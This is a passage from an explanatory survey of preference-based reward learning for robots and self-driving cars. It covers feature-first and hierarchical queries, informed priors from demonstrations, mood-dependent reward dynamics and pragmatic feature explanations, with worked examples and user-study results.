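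People might not need to give a reason every time. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained a reward model on comparisons in which a simulated arm should handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube in each task was always the same colour, so the model could wrongly learn to rely on colour instead of size. After the researchers swapped the colours, a model trained without reasons predicted 54% of preferences correctly in the picking task. Accuracy was 82% when every training comparison included the reason "the cube is larger", and 78% when only a quarter did.

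A car that asked for a reason after every fourth comparison would add little to the passenger's work. In this experiment, a program wrote the reasons and they were always correct, but Hwang and colleagues point out that people's reasons may be noisy or hard to collect. With only a quarter as many reasons, each mistaken one would make up a larger share of the car's evidence.

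## Naming the feature before the comparison

A *feature-first query* asks for the reason before the choice, whereas a rich query asks for it afterward. The car shows two trajectories and asks which feature makes the biggest difference between them for the passenger. If the passenger says "speed", the car asks which trajectory is better on speed alone. This second question is narrower than an ordinary comparison because the passenger can ignore lane position, distance and all other features.

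The car can treat both answers as noisy evidence about the same weights, as Basu and colleagues do for rich queries. If $q$ is the pair of trajectories, $f$ the feature the passenger names and $c$ the trajectory they pick on that feature, then

$$P(f, c \mid \theta, q) = P(f \mid \theta, q)\,P(c \mid f, \theta, q)$$

The first factor is the softmax for feature answers, with the absolute value taken around the whole product of weight and difference. The second is the noisy-rational model with a single feature in place of the total reward:

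$$P(c = A \mid f, \theta, q) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,\theta_f\,(\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B))}}$$

This product follows from the chain rule of probability, so it doesn't require the two answers to be independent. The model for rich queries does assume independence, so it can count the same evidence twice.

In the earlier example, A is faster than B by 1 and keeps 0.5 more distance. Both rationality coefficients are 2. Suppose the passenger names speed and then picks A as better on speed.

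| Candidate | Chance of naming speed | Belief after "speed" | Chance of picking A on speed | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly speed (0.9, 0.3) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Mostly distance (0.3, 0.9) | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.28 |

The rich query left the first candidate at 0.68 after the same two answers, "A" and "speed". Its comparison added speed and distance together, so the chance of picking A was nearly equal under the two candidates (0.89 and 0.82). Comparing on speed alone separates the candidates better. Averaged over all possible answers, the feature-first query gives 0.15 bits for this pair and the rich query gives 0.13.

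The advantage disappears when A is faster by 2 and B keeps 2 more distance. For this pair, the feature-first query gives 0.62 bits and the rich query gives 0.79, although the 0.79 includes some double counting. Naming the feature provides 0.59 of the 0.62 bits, so the comparison on that feature adds almost nothing. The feature-first query doesn't make the passenger weigh speed against distance, as an ordinary comparison of the same pair would.

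### Direction without size

Even the modest gain in the first example depends on the passenger making mistakes. Under both candidates, the passenger likes speed, and A is faster. The chances of picking A, 0.86 and 0.65, differ only because a passenger who cares less about speed is modeled as picking the slower car by accident more often. If the passenger never made mistakes in this comparison, they would pick A under either candidate and the belief would stay at 0.66.

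An error-free choice on one feature shows only whether $\theta_f\,(\Phi_f(A) - \Phi_f(B))$ is positive. The car can compute the feature difference from the trajectories, so the choice reveals only the sign of the weight. A passenger with a weight of 0.01 on speed gives the same answer as one with a weight of 0.9. After one such comparison for each of the seven driving features, further single-feature comparisons would add no information. Common sense could supply some of the signs beforehand.

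People do make mistakes, but perhaps not in the way the formula assumes. Someone who mildly prefers speed presumably knows it, and is unlikely to pick the slower car 35% of the time when asked about speed alone. If they answer consistently, the car's learned reward will give speed a large weight.

With a rich query, the robot has to infer the sign of a feature's weight from a comparison of whole trajectories, so asking about the sign directly can still be worthwhile. The comparison behind the lorry couldn't distinguish the cautious passenger, with weights (0.4, 0.6) on speed and distance, from the one who dislikes speed, with weights (−0.5, 0). If the passenger named speed, the probability of the second candidate rose to 73%, with both coefficients at 1. If they then say that the slower trajectory is better on speed, it rises to 87%, because the second candidate would give that answer with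 probability 0.73 and the cautious one, who likes speed, with probability 0.31.

The relative sizes of the weights have to come from the first answer. In the worked example, an error-free answer of "speed" meant that the weight on speed was at least half the weight on distance. The car can change this threshold by showing a different pair. If speed differs by 1 and distance by 2, naming speed means that its weight is at least twice the weight on distance. If a passenger names speed for the first pair and distance for the second, the ratio of speed's weight to distance's is between 0.5 and 2, and a third pair with equal differences would show whether it is above or below 1.

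If nobody answers a feature question, someone has to specify the trade-offs between features another way. *MAPL* (2026), a paper on robot locomotion, includes them in its instructions for judging pairs of trajectories. Following the commanded linear velocity counts three times as much as following the angular velocity, and gait matters only when both trajectories follow the commands very closely. An engineer who knows the task can write such a rule, but for a passenger's driving style, these proportions are what the car has to learn.

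### Can people put one feature first?

No robot study appears to have tested asking a person to name the dominant feature and then compare trajectories on it. There is some evidence on the individual steps.

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 participants to inform their labelling interface and found that most considered their criteria in a hierarchical order when they compared videos of a robot arm. All 12 put either safety or efficiency first. Naming a feature before comparing may therefore be close to what people already do. But the participants found it hard to set priorities, and their criteria were broader than a robot's features. Safety, for instance, covered collisions, distance and contact force, so a person who says "safety" hasn't told the robot which weight to change.

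In *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021), Chen, Boggess and colleagues asked 100 people online how a robot should cross a grid map when its objectives were to keep its route short, avoid risk and collect packages. In one set of questions, participants saw only the names of two objectives and chose the more important one. In another, they saw two routes, each the best possible for a different objective, and chose which the robot should take. They also assigned percentages to the objectives directly and rated each objective on a scale.

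The researchers combined the four sets of answers into a range of weights for each person. People preferred a route based on their own weights to an arbitrary one 63% of the time, clearly better than chance. The study doesn't give separate results for the four methods, so it's unclear whether comparing names worked better or worse than comparing routes. No participant chose an objective and then compared two routes on it alone.

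Comparing features by name alone is also ambiguous, because whether distance matters more than risk depends on the amount of each. Two people with identical weights could answer differently because one imagined a long detour and the other a short one. A feature-first query avoids this problem by asking about a particular pair of trajectories, which fixes the amounts.

People may also overstate a feature's importance when they have seen no alternatives. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2019), users first drew traffic rules, such as one-way roads, slow zones and areas to avoid, on a map of an industrial site. The robot then showed them a path next to an alternative that might break some of the rules but take less time. It learned from their choices how much time each rule was worth to them.

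Nearly all the users accepted alternatives that relaxed their original rules. Within 20 comparisons, the revised rules improved the robot's performance by 14% on average, and the users whose rules had slowed it down the most gained the most. The users also settled on the features before comparing anything, but their comparisons set each rule against time, so the answers could show how large a weight was, which a comparison on one feature can't do.

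### When the robot names the feature

In the closest design that researchers have tested, the robot names the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Helena Merker, Nick Walker and Andreea Bobu, October 2026) starts with a robot that has already learned from a person's demonstrations. The robot works out which features the demonstrations taught badly and asks the person to focus on those when comparing trajectories. It names the feature it is least sure about, which may not be the one that matters most to the person.

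The diagnosis comes from an earlier method that the same team presented in *Robots That Know What to Ask* at a robotics conference in July 2026. The method relies on how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep the mug upright every time, but pass a laptop at 10 centimetres in one demonstration and 60 in the next. The steady tilt suggests that the person was paying attention to the mug's angle, while the varying distance suggests that they were not attending to the laptop.

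How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature. The researchers therefore simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible subset of the features, and recorded how much each feature varied when the demonstrator attended to it and when they didn't. Let $U$ be a possible set of poorly taught features and $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of feature $i$ across the real demonstrations. The robot computes

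$$P(U \mid \sigma_1^2, \dots, \sigma_k^2) \propto P(U)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i)$$

where $o_i$ is 0 if feature $i$ belongs to $U$ and 1 otherwise, and picks the most probable set. If the observed variation in laptop distance is four times as likely from a demonstrator who ignored the laptop, then including the laptop in $U$ makes the set four times as probable, apart from the effect of $P(U)$.

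High variance in a feature may also mean that the person doesn't care about it. For example, nobody keeps a constant distance from an apple on the table. The robot therefore queries a language model for the features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, and sets the others aside. This works for apples, but because the answer describes a typical person, it can't reveal that a particular user is indifferent to something most people care about.

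In the earlier method, the robot named the poorly taught feature and asked for new demonstrations. Twelve people taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot had named the feature. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot had named the feature, and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

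People did change what they demonstrated, but most of that gain depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. Because the robot had told people which feature to focus on, it treated their demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight instead, the reward in the named-feature condition fell by 0.017. When they applied the feature-focused weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

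### Correcting the belief

The October method keeps the diagnosis and replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons. The robot first summarises what it learned from the original demonstrations as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean and a spread for each weight. It then edits this distribution according to the diagnosis:

| How the demonstrations taught the feature | Mean of its weight | Precision |
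|---|---|---|
| Well | As learned | As learned |
| Badly | 0 | 0, so every value is equally plausible |
| Not relevant to the task | 0 | High, so the weight stays near zero |

*Precision* is the inverse of variance, so a high precision means a narrow distribution. To set the precision for irrelevant features, the robot asks the language model about each feature ten times and multiplies the share of "irrelevant" votes by the median precision of the well-taught features. If eight of the ten votes are "irrelevant", the precision is 80% of that median. The resulting distribution is the *informed prior*, the robot's belief before it asks any questions.

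The robot also changes its model of the answers. In place of a single rationality coefficient, each question has one coefficient $\beta_i$ per feature:

$$P(A \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,(\Phi_i(A) - \Phi_i(B))}}$$

If the robot gives no explanation, it assumes the person attends to everything, so it gives all the coefficients the same positive value. If it says it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asks the person to focus on that, it keeps the coefficient for laptop distance and sets the rest to zero.

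With one named feature, this formula is the same as the second factor of a feature-first query. The first factor is missing because the robot's choice of feature contains no information about the person's weights. The person never says whether the laptop matters more than the tilt of the mug. The robot can't determine this from the demonstrations either, because it learned about the laptop poorly from them.

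### What happened in simulation

Merker, Walker and Bobu simulated a robot arm in two scenes, each with four features that mattered and four irrelevant objects. The arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person in one scene, and a sharp utensil near a stove, a person and an overhead rack in the other. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered comparisons. The researchers measured success as the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the robot ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set.

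The gains already described, 13.0% on average after five questions and at most 30.8%, are in this score. They measure the improvement of the informed prior, without explanations, over the standard method, which starts from the uncorrected belief. The average covers 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The largest gain came in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had ignored both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Converting the belief to a Gaussian did worse on its own than the standard method. Pulling only the irrelevant weights towards zero gave part of the improvement.

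The researchers also ran the learned rewards on a real Franka arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected distance from the cat, the arm still carried the knife too close after ten questions with the standard method, but kept it clear with the informed prior. When the neglected feature was whether the blade pointed at the cat, even random questions did about as well, apparently because so many of the available trajectories differed in where the blade pointed.

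With two neglected features, learning was about as fast with explanations as without them. With one neglected feature, the score with explanations rose quickly over the first few questions but then declined.

The early gain comes from correcting the informed prior. This prior starts with a mean weight of zero for the neglected feature, so the robot at first behaves as if the laptop didn't matter. A few answers about the laptop alone are enough to establish that the person wants the cup kept away from it. Later answers mostly repeat this information, but they continue to affect the robot's estimate of the weight.

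Suppose the robot considers weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on laptop distance equally likely, and the person always picks the trajectory further from the laptop. If $\beta$ times the difference in distance is 2, the probability of each such choice is 0.65, 0.77 and 0.86 under the three weights, respectively. After ten choices, the robot assigns the weights probabilities of 4%, 24% and 72%. It favors 0.9 even if the true weight is 0.3, as long as the person makes no mistakes. If the person instead made mistakes as often as the model predicts, those wrong answers would eventually correct the estimate.

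The weight vector has a maximum length of 1, so when the laptop's weight rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the maximum combined length of the other weights falls from 0.80 to 0.44. The robot gives more and more weight to the laptop and gradually stops taking into account whether the coffee spills. The person can't correct this because every question includes an instruction to ignore the mug's tilt. When two features are neglected, the person still has to balance those two against each other, which may be why the decline didn't appear in that case.

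Explanations did even worse with the uncorrected belief, and their scores stayed below the standard method's in both scenes. The demonstrations had accidentally taught the robot preferences about apples and sponges, and a person who looks only at the laptop never contradicts them.

### Twelve people and a mug of coffee

The researchers then tested both parts of the method on 12 people, using the coffee scene in simulation. Each person taught the robot with the informed prior, with an explanation, with both, and with neither. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions about a robot that had learned the laptop feature badly and ten about one that had learned the distance to the person badly.

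After ten questions, both the informed prior and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each beat the plain version when used alone, with no significant difference between the two, and the combination did best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose easier to understand (p = 0.026). They did not significantly change whether people felt the questions covered the important parts of the task.

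| Condition | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior only | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation only | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations reduced workload by about 30% (p = 0.002), while the informed prior had no effect on it. People tended to rank the two conditions with explanations higher, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.231).

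The study gave the robot the correct diagnosis of which feature the demonstrations had neglected in every condition that used one, so the results show how well the method works when the diagnosis is right. A wrong diagnosis could do more damage with explanations than without them, since the robot would direct the person's attention to a feature it had already learned and away from the one it needed to ask about. A simulated demonstrator, rather than the participants, produced the demonstrations once, and everyone started from the same belief. This probably made the results more uniform than if each person had taught the robot.

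The researchers had also told participants to prefer trajectories that kept the mug upright, close to the table, and away from both the laptop and the person. A question about the laptop therefore had a right answer, the trajectory that stayed further from it. Unsurprisingly, people found this easier than weighing four objectives at once. The experiment shows that people can follow such an instruction and that the robot learns from their answers, but it does not show that people can judge a feature on which they have no settled opinion.

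With the uncorrected belief, explanations made real people's answers more useful (p = 0.001), whereas in the simulations they made answers less useful. Without an explanation, the simulated person attended to all the features equally. Real people probably don't, and may overlook the one the robot is asking about. They may also still pay some attention to the other features when told to focus on one, in which case their answers would still contain some information about the balance.

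In their comments, participants disagreed about whether they wanted this help. One found teaching "definitely easier" after hearing where the robot was unsure. Another wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and a third "liked balancing" the features themselves. The second participant had noticed a gap in the method, since someone told to focus on the laptop still doesn't know which trajectory to choose when the one further from the laptop also tips the mug.

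Comparisons had a lower workload than guiding the arm by hand, mostly because they took less physical effort. Physical demand was 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons with explanations and 31.7 for the demonstrations in the earlier study (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 and 24.2, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.205). When the researchers left out physical demand, the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7, so there is little sign that comparisons required less thought.

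Merker, Walker and Bobu suggest that as the robot resolves the neglected features, later questions should widen the person's attention to include the other objectives again. They have not tested when to do this, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, they propose that the robot could first name the features it is uncertain about and ask whether they matter to the user. That would identify a user who doesn't care about the laptop, which the language model can't do. To learn how much the laptop matters compared with spilled coffee, the robot would still have to ask which of the two made the bigger difference, or show whole trajectories that trade one off against the other.

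## Hierarchical queries for preferences that change

The methods so far assume that the passenger's reward weights never change. But someone who normally leaves plenty of room may start tailgating after ten minutes behind a slow car. Basu, Biyik and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019). They tried to learn separate weights for each of the passenger's moods, and what causes switches between them. Bıyık's 2022 dissertation covers the same work.

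A *hierarchical query* is a chain of short clips:

1. The car shows an opening scene, which is meant to put the passenger in a certain mood. The passenger doesn't answer anything yet.
2. The car shows two continuations of the scene and asks which one the passenger prefers.
3. The car shows two continuations of the preferred trajectory and asks again.

Basu's dissertation uses "rich query" for both these chains and a comparison followed by a feature question, but the chains contain no feature questions. The hierarchy is temporal because each new comparison starts where the preferred trajectory from the previous one ended.

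### When another car cuts in

In Basu's main example, a white car tries to merge in front of the passenger's car. At first, the passenger prefers to slow down and let it in. The white car still cuts in close and then drives slowly, so the frustrated passenger now wants to speed up and overtake.

This version of the example uses invented numbers. The features are speed and closeness to other cars, and in both comparisons the pushy option scores 2 higher than the polite one on each feature. In a cooperative mood, the passenger's weights are (0.3, −0.9), so the polite option is better by 1.2. In a competitive mood, they are (0.9, −0.3), so the pushy option is better by 1.2. With a rationality coefficient of 2, the passenger picks the better option 92% of the time in either mood.

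Suppose the passenger picks the polite option and then the pushy one. If the car fits a single list of weights, neither mood's weights match this well, because under each of them one answer is a mistake. The pair of answers has a probability of 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.08, under either mood's weights. Weights of (0.6, −0.6) make the two options equally good, so each answer has a probability of 0.5 and the pair has a probability of 0.25. The evidence therefore favours these weights by 3.3 to 1, and after five such chains by about 380 to 1.

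The car would treat the passenger's change of mood as noise and infer that they don't mind whether it yields or pushes ahead, when they had a clear preference both times.

### One list of weights per mood

Basu and colleagues replace the single reward with *reward dynamics*, which have two parts. The first is a list of weights $\theta_m$ for each mood $m$, which the passenger uses to compare trajectories in the usual noisy-rational way. The second is a rule for how events change the mood.

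The rule gives each mood a score for the clip the passenger has just watched. The score is a weighted sum of the clip's features, with its own weights $\gamma_m$. The higher a mood's score, the more likely the passenger is to be in that mood for the next comparison. With two moods and no built-in tendency towards either, the chance of mood 1 after clip $\xi$ is

$$P(\text{mood } 1 \mid \xi) = \frac{e^{\gamma_1\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}{e^{\gamma_1\cdot\Phi(\xi)} + e^{\gamma_2\cdot\Phi(\xi)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}$$

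The car learns only the difference $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$, because only the difference matters. Basu describes the idea behind the rule as a driver's regret. A calm driver who gets cut off might think that a more aggressive driver would have left no gap, and become more aggressive. The driver might also stay calm, so the rule gives probabilities.

The car never observes the mood. To find the probability of an answer, it therefore adds up the possibilities, weighting each mood by its probability. If $\xi_0$ is the opening scene, $\xi_1$ the trajectory the passenger prefers in the first comparison, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ the two answers, then

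$$P(a_1, a_2 \mid \theta, \gamma) = \sum_{m_1}\sum_{m_2} P(m_1 \mid \xi_0)\,P(a_1 \mid \theta_{m_1})\,P(m_2 \mid \xi_1)\,P(a_2 \mid \theta_{m_2})$$

With this probability, the car updates its belief about both kinds of weights at once.

To continue the example, let mood 1 be competitive and let $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$ be (−0.5, 0.8), so that slow driving and close cars both make a competitive mood more likely. The opening scene is fast and open, with feature totals of (5, 0.5) and a score of −2.1, which gives an 11% chance of a competitive mood. The clip in which the white car cuts in has totals of (2, 3) and a score of 1.4, which raises the chance to 80%.

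| Passenger | Chance of picking the polite option first | Chance of then picking the pushy option | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative (0.3, −0.9) | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Always competitive (0.9, −0.3) | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Always indifferent between the options (0.6, −0.6) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Changes mood | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Assuming that the passenger changes mood explains the answers 2.5 times as well as assuming that the passenger is indifferent. One chain is weak evidence, though, because a model with two moods can explain many things, including an occasional slip by a passenger whose mood never changed. Many chains should make it possible to tell mood changes from slips, since a real change of mood would follow being cut off, while slips could happen at any time.

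### What the chain adds

The full model also allows for moods that last. The designer can supply a table of how likely each mood is to follow any other. With defensive, neutral and aggressive moods, for instance, the table could make it unlikely for a person to go from defensive to aggressive without passing through neutral.

In the version they tested, Basu and colleagues used two moods and made every change equally likely beforehand. This simplifies the calculation, but it makes the mood in the second comparison depend only on the clip just before it. A furious passenger who watches one pleasant clip is then as likely to be calm as any other passenger who watches it. The double sum splits into two factors, one per answer, so a chain gives the same evidence as two unconnected comparisons, each with its own opening scene. With a chain, the passenger still watches one fewer clip, and the events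 may feel more natural in sequence.

This version relies mainly on the opening scene. Comparisons alone can't always reveal that a passenger has two moods. If the passenger in the example were cooperative half the time and competitive half the time, regardless of what had happened before, they would pick each option 50% of the time, just like the indifferent passenger. The car can tell these passengers apart on this pair only if it asks the same question after different events and gets different answers.

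Bıyık's dissertation describes another way to learn about several moods, in which people rank a set of trajectories instead of choosing between two. Each ranking comes from a single mood, so it shows which preferences go together. A theorem guarantees that enough rankings of six trajectories can identify two moods. In simulations with two sets of weights, a learner designed for only one set made no progress, while the error of a learner designed for two fell steadily.

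But ranking six clips is much more work than choosing between two. The method also learns only how often each mood occurs, not what causes it, so a car couldn't determine which set of weights to use after another driver cuts in.

### Hundreds of queries in simulation

Basu and colleagues tested the chains in simulated driving with five of the seven driving features, leaving out reversing and use of the right-hand lane. With two moods, the system has to learn 15 numbers (five weights per mood and five for the mood changes), compared with five for a single reward. Each chain has four possible answers, so it gives at most 2 bits of information.

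For each query, the car picked one of 10,000 randomly generated chains, either by volume removal or at random. The simulated passengers always moved to the more probable mood and chose the better trajectory. The table shows the average alignment between learned and true weights after 600 queries, for five sets of true weights. An alignment of 1 means the learned weights point in the same direction as the true weights.

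| What the car learned | Active selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for mood 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Weights for mood 2 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Weights for mood changes | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Active selection helped with only one of the three. According to Basu, that difference was significant, but the test used only five sets of weights, and the other two results slightly favour random selection. Volume removal may be part of the reason, because it favours questions with unpredictable answers. If a clip leaves the passenger equally likely to be in either mood, the next answer is hard to predict even when the car has already learned both lists of weights. Bıyık notes that information gain could replace volume removal here too, but the dissertation doesn't report a test of this.

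The absolute figures are also modest, and none reaches 0.9, the level that counted as close to the true weights in the 2018 simulations. Six hundred chains contain 1,200 comparisons, too many to ask of a passenger.

The weights for mood changes were also slow to learn when the simulated passengers made mistakes. Basu attributes this to *label switching*. Nothing in the answers determines which mood is "mood 1", so swapping the two moods throughout the model leaves every probability the same. The car can then average over both versions, which blurs the estimates. The researchers required the first mood-change weight to be larger for mood 1 than for mood 2, but this didn't fully solve the problem.

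They also varied how much time the simulated passengers spent in each mood, with some passengers in one mood 80% of the time. The car learned the weights for both moods, but it learned those for the more common mood faster. This makes sense because an answer is mainly evidence about the mood the passenger is in when they give it. A real car would therefore take longest to learn the rare moods, but a passenger who is seldom in a hurry may care a lot about how the car drives when they are.

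### Ten people and two similar moods

The user study had ten participants. The researchers first learned a general model from 50 hierarchical queries and used it as the starting belief for each person, so that learning would begin from a reasonable model of legal driving. After updating the model with a participant's answers, they showed the participant an opening scene followed by five continuations. Two were the best trajectories under the weights learned for the two moods. Another two came from randomly altered versions of those weights, and the last came from weights altered much more. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how much they would like to ride in each car.

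They rated the learned weights highest, a statistically significant result, and the most heavily altered weights lowest. This suggests that the car had learned something about good driving. But it is not evidence for moods, because the study did not test a car that learned a single list of weights from the same answers. Such a car would probably also have been rated higher than versions of it with altered weights.

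The random changes were also large, with a standard deviation of half the length of the learned weight vector. If this applied to each of the five weights separately, a typical change would be about as long as the vector itself, ignoring the limits that the researchers set to keep the driving legal.

The test of whether people's preferences change was inconclusive. Participants sometimes gave high ratings to one mood's trajectory and sometimes to the other's, but which one they rated highly didn't depend significantly on the mood they were supposed to be in. The two lists of weights the car learned for each person were also similar. Averaged over the trajectories in the database, the rewards under the two lists differed by 6% to 12%, depending on the person.

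That percentage is a poor measure of how different two moods are. Weights of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) give the same average reward if the two features have the same average, yet they can rank trajectories in opposite orders. The weights are stronger evidence that the moods were similar, since they mostly pointed the same way. In both moods, people liked speed and disliked being close to other cars.

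Basu and Bıyık attribute the similarity to legal driving covering only a small part of all possible rewards. Bıyık adds that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. Both explanations are plausible, since Basu's simulator showed the cars from above and the passenger had nowhere to be. It may also be that these ten people didn't change their preferences much. A better test would measure mood separately, for example by asking people how annoyed they were after the opening scene.

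### When the situation changes instead of the mood

The behaviour a person wants from a robot can change even when their values stay the same. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a kitchen robot that may reach across a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. The person wants safety in both cases, but distance from the stove matters only when it is hot.

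The method learns an adjusted version of each feature that takes the situation into account. For instance, when the stove is off, every distance from it counts the same. To learn this, the robot names a feature, shows two situations and asks in which one it respects that feature better, or whether there is no difference. The robot respects "distance from the laptop" less well when it holds a full mug close to the laptop than when it holds an empty one there. It then learns from ordinary comparisons how to weigh the adjusted features against each other.

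In simulated tasks with a robot arm, this method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as methods that learned the effects of context indirectly from many training tasks. That figure excludes the questions about individual features. In the tests where context affected only one feature, each method first received 100 training questions. In a study with 12 people, participants could teach the robot their own rules about context, which differed from person to person.

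The approach suits causes that appear in the robot's description of the scene, such as a hot stove. A passenger's irritation doesn't appear there, but a car could record whether another driver had cut in during the last minute and learn how this changes the importance of speed, without modeling hidden moods. This would be simpler than reward dynamics if the same events affected a passenger in the same way every time.

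### Adding a feature question to the chain

Basu's framework allows a follow-up to be either another comparison or a question about the reason for a choice, but neither dissertation reports testing both in one chain. A feature question could help the car distinguish a changed weight from a careless answer, though this is an inference from the models rather than a reported result.

Suppose the car has the weights for both moods from the earlier example, both rationality coefficients are 2, and the car's estimate of the probability that the passenger has become competitive is only 10%. The passenger then picks the pushy option. This raises the probability to 55%, so it is still unclear whether the passenger's mood has changed or they made a mistake. The car then asks which feature made the difference. The answer "speed" would raise the probability to 93%, while "closeness to other cars" would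 lower it to 10%. Repeating the comparison could also expose a mistake, but the passenger might have calmed down by then.

But a passenger who only looks for a reason that fits their choice would say "speed" even after choosing the pushy option by mistake, because speed is its only advantage. A feature-first query might avoid this, since the passenger would name the feature before having a choice to defend.

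The car could also choose a pair in which one trajectory is better on both features. If that trajectory is faster by 1 and less close to other cars by 1, the passenger picks it 92% of the time in either mood, so the choice doesn't reveal the mood. But a competitive passenger would name speed as the reason with probability 0.77, and a cooperative one with probability 0.23. Both reasons fit the choice, so the answer can reveal the mood even if the passenger is only justifying what they picked.

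Response time is another possible signal, and it doesn't require an extra question. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses it to adapt to shifting preferences, on the grounds that response times show how strong a preference is, while the choice shows only its direction. A quick decision to overtake might therefore reflect a real change of mood, but it might also be a careless tap on the screen, which a feature question would be more likely to catch.

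Stopping an annoyed passenger to ask a feature question might change their mood, and the answer wouldn't directly tell the car what had annoyed them. Basu suggests a different follow-up that might identify the cause: "would this choice change had the white car behaved differently?" That question concerns the weights for mood changes, which had the lowest alignment under active selection in the simulations.

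## Naming several features, using words, and missing features

If a feature question accepts only one answer, people must choose arbitrarily when two features mattered equally to them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead asked people to compare two options on every feature and let them describe in words which features were important. The tasks were choosing mushrooms and booking flights rather than controlling robots, but the learned reward was a weighted sum of features, as it is for the car.

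Each mushroom has six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell), each with three possible values. Smell, for example, can be stinky, neutral or pleasant. For each pair of mushrooms, the person gives seven answers, first saying which is better overall, then which has the better texture, the better colour and so on.

The learner gives every value of a feature a score, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up. To fit both kinds of answer at once, it minimises a combined loss:

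$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{pairs}} + w\,L_{\text{features}}$$

Each part adds up $-\log P$ over the answers, where $P$ is the probability that the noisy-rational model gives to an answer. $L_{\text{pairs}}$ compares the total rewards of two mushrooms, and $L_{\text{features}}$ compares their scores on one feature at a time. The weight $w$ sets how much the feature answers count, and 0.5 worked best. The paper calls this weight β, but it is unrelated to the rationality coefficient. The result is a single best-fitting reward rather than a probability distribution over possible rewards.

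The weights don't appear in $L_{\text{features}}$. As with the single-feature comparisons in feature-first queries, an answer about smell shows that pleasant is better than stinky, but not how much smell matters. Information about the weights has to come from the overall comparisons, or from what the person describes as important.

### What an unmentioned feature implies

If someone explains a choice by colour and shape, a listener would normally infer that weight had little to do with it. Peng and colleagues turn this inference into extra training data. In their example, a person prefers option (0, 1) to option (10, 2) and says that the first feature decided it (perhaps it measures how poisonous the mushroom is). If the second feature didn't matter, swapping its two values shouldn't change the answer. The learner therefore adds a second pair with the same answer:

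| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | (0, 1) | (10, 2) |
| New pair | (0, 2) | (10, 1) |

If the person makes no mistakes, the original answer means that $-10\theta_1 - \theta_2 > 0$, and the new one means that $-10\theta_1 + \theta_2 > 0$. Together they require $\theta_1$ to be negative and $|\theta_2|$ to be less than $10|\theta_1|$. The original answer holds for 50% of the possible directions of the weight vector and both answers together hold for 47%, so the new answer excludes very little. If the two options had also differed by 10 on the second feature, the 47% would have fallen to 25%. Leaving out a feature is informative mainly when the options differ a lot on it.

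With two features, the swap leads to the same conclusion as an error-free rich query, namely that the named feature contributed more than the other. With more features, it leads to a stronger conclusion. The learner makes a new pair for every combination of unmentioned features, so it gets up to 31 extra pairs when a person names one feature out of six. All of these can be right only if the named feature contributed more than the other five *added together*. An error-free rich query implies only that the named feature contributed more than each of them separately.

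Peng and colleagues swap only the values that appear in the pair, so they assume that the unmentioned features didn't matter for this choice. They could have filled in every possible value, but that would mean assuming that those features never matter to this person, so they chose the more cautious option.

### Mushrooms, flights and 36 people

The simulated users answered every question correctly, according to rewards in which one, three or all six features mattered. The measure was the probability the learned reward gave to the truly best mushrooms. Feature comparisons and descriptions each improved on overall comparisons alone, and the combination did best for all three kinds of reward.

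The gain was largest when few features mattered. This fits how swapping works, since it allows up to seven extra pairs when a description names three of six features and none when it names all six. According to the paper, descriptions helped even when all six mattered, which is hard to explain unless some of the randomly drawn weights were zero.

The simulated users also listed the features that mattered to them in general, regardless of which pair they had just seen. The swaps were safe because an unmentioned feature always had a weight of zero.

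The flight task used descriptions that real people had written for an earlier study. Flights had eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. The descriptions were often untidy; one read "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model, converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, the full method again learned faster than comparisons alone. But people had described a whole reward function rather than explained a particular choice, so the test gives little evidence of how completely people explain single choices.

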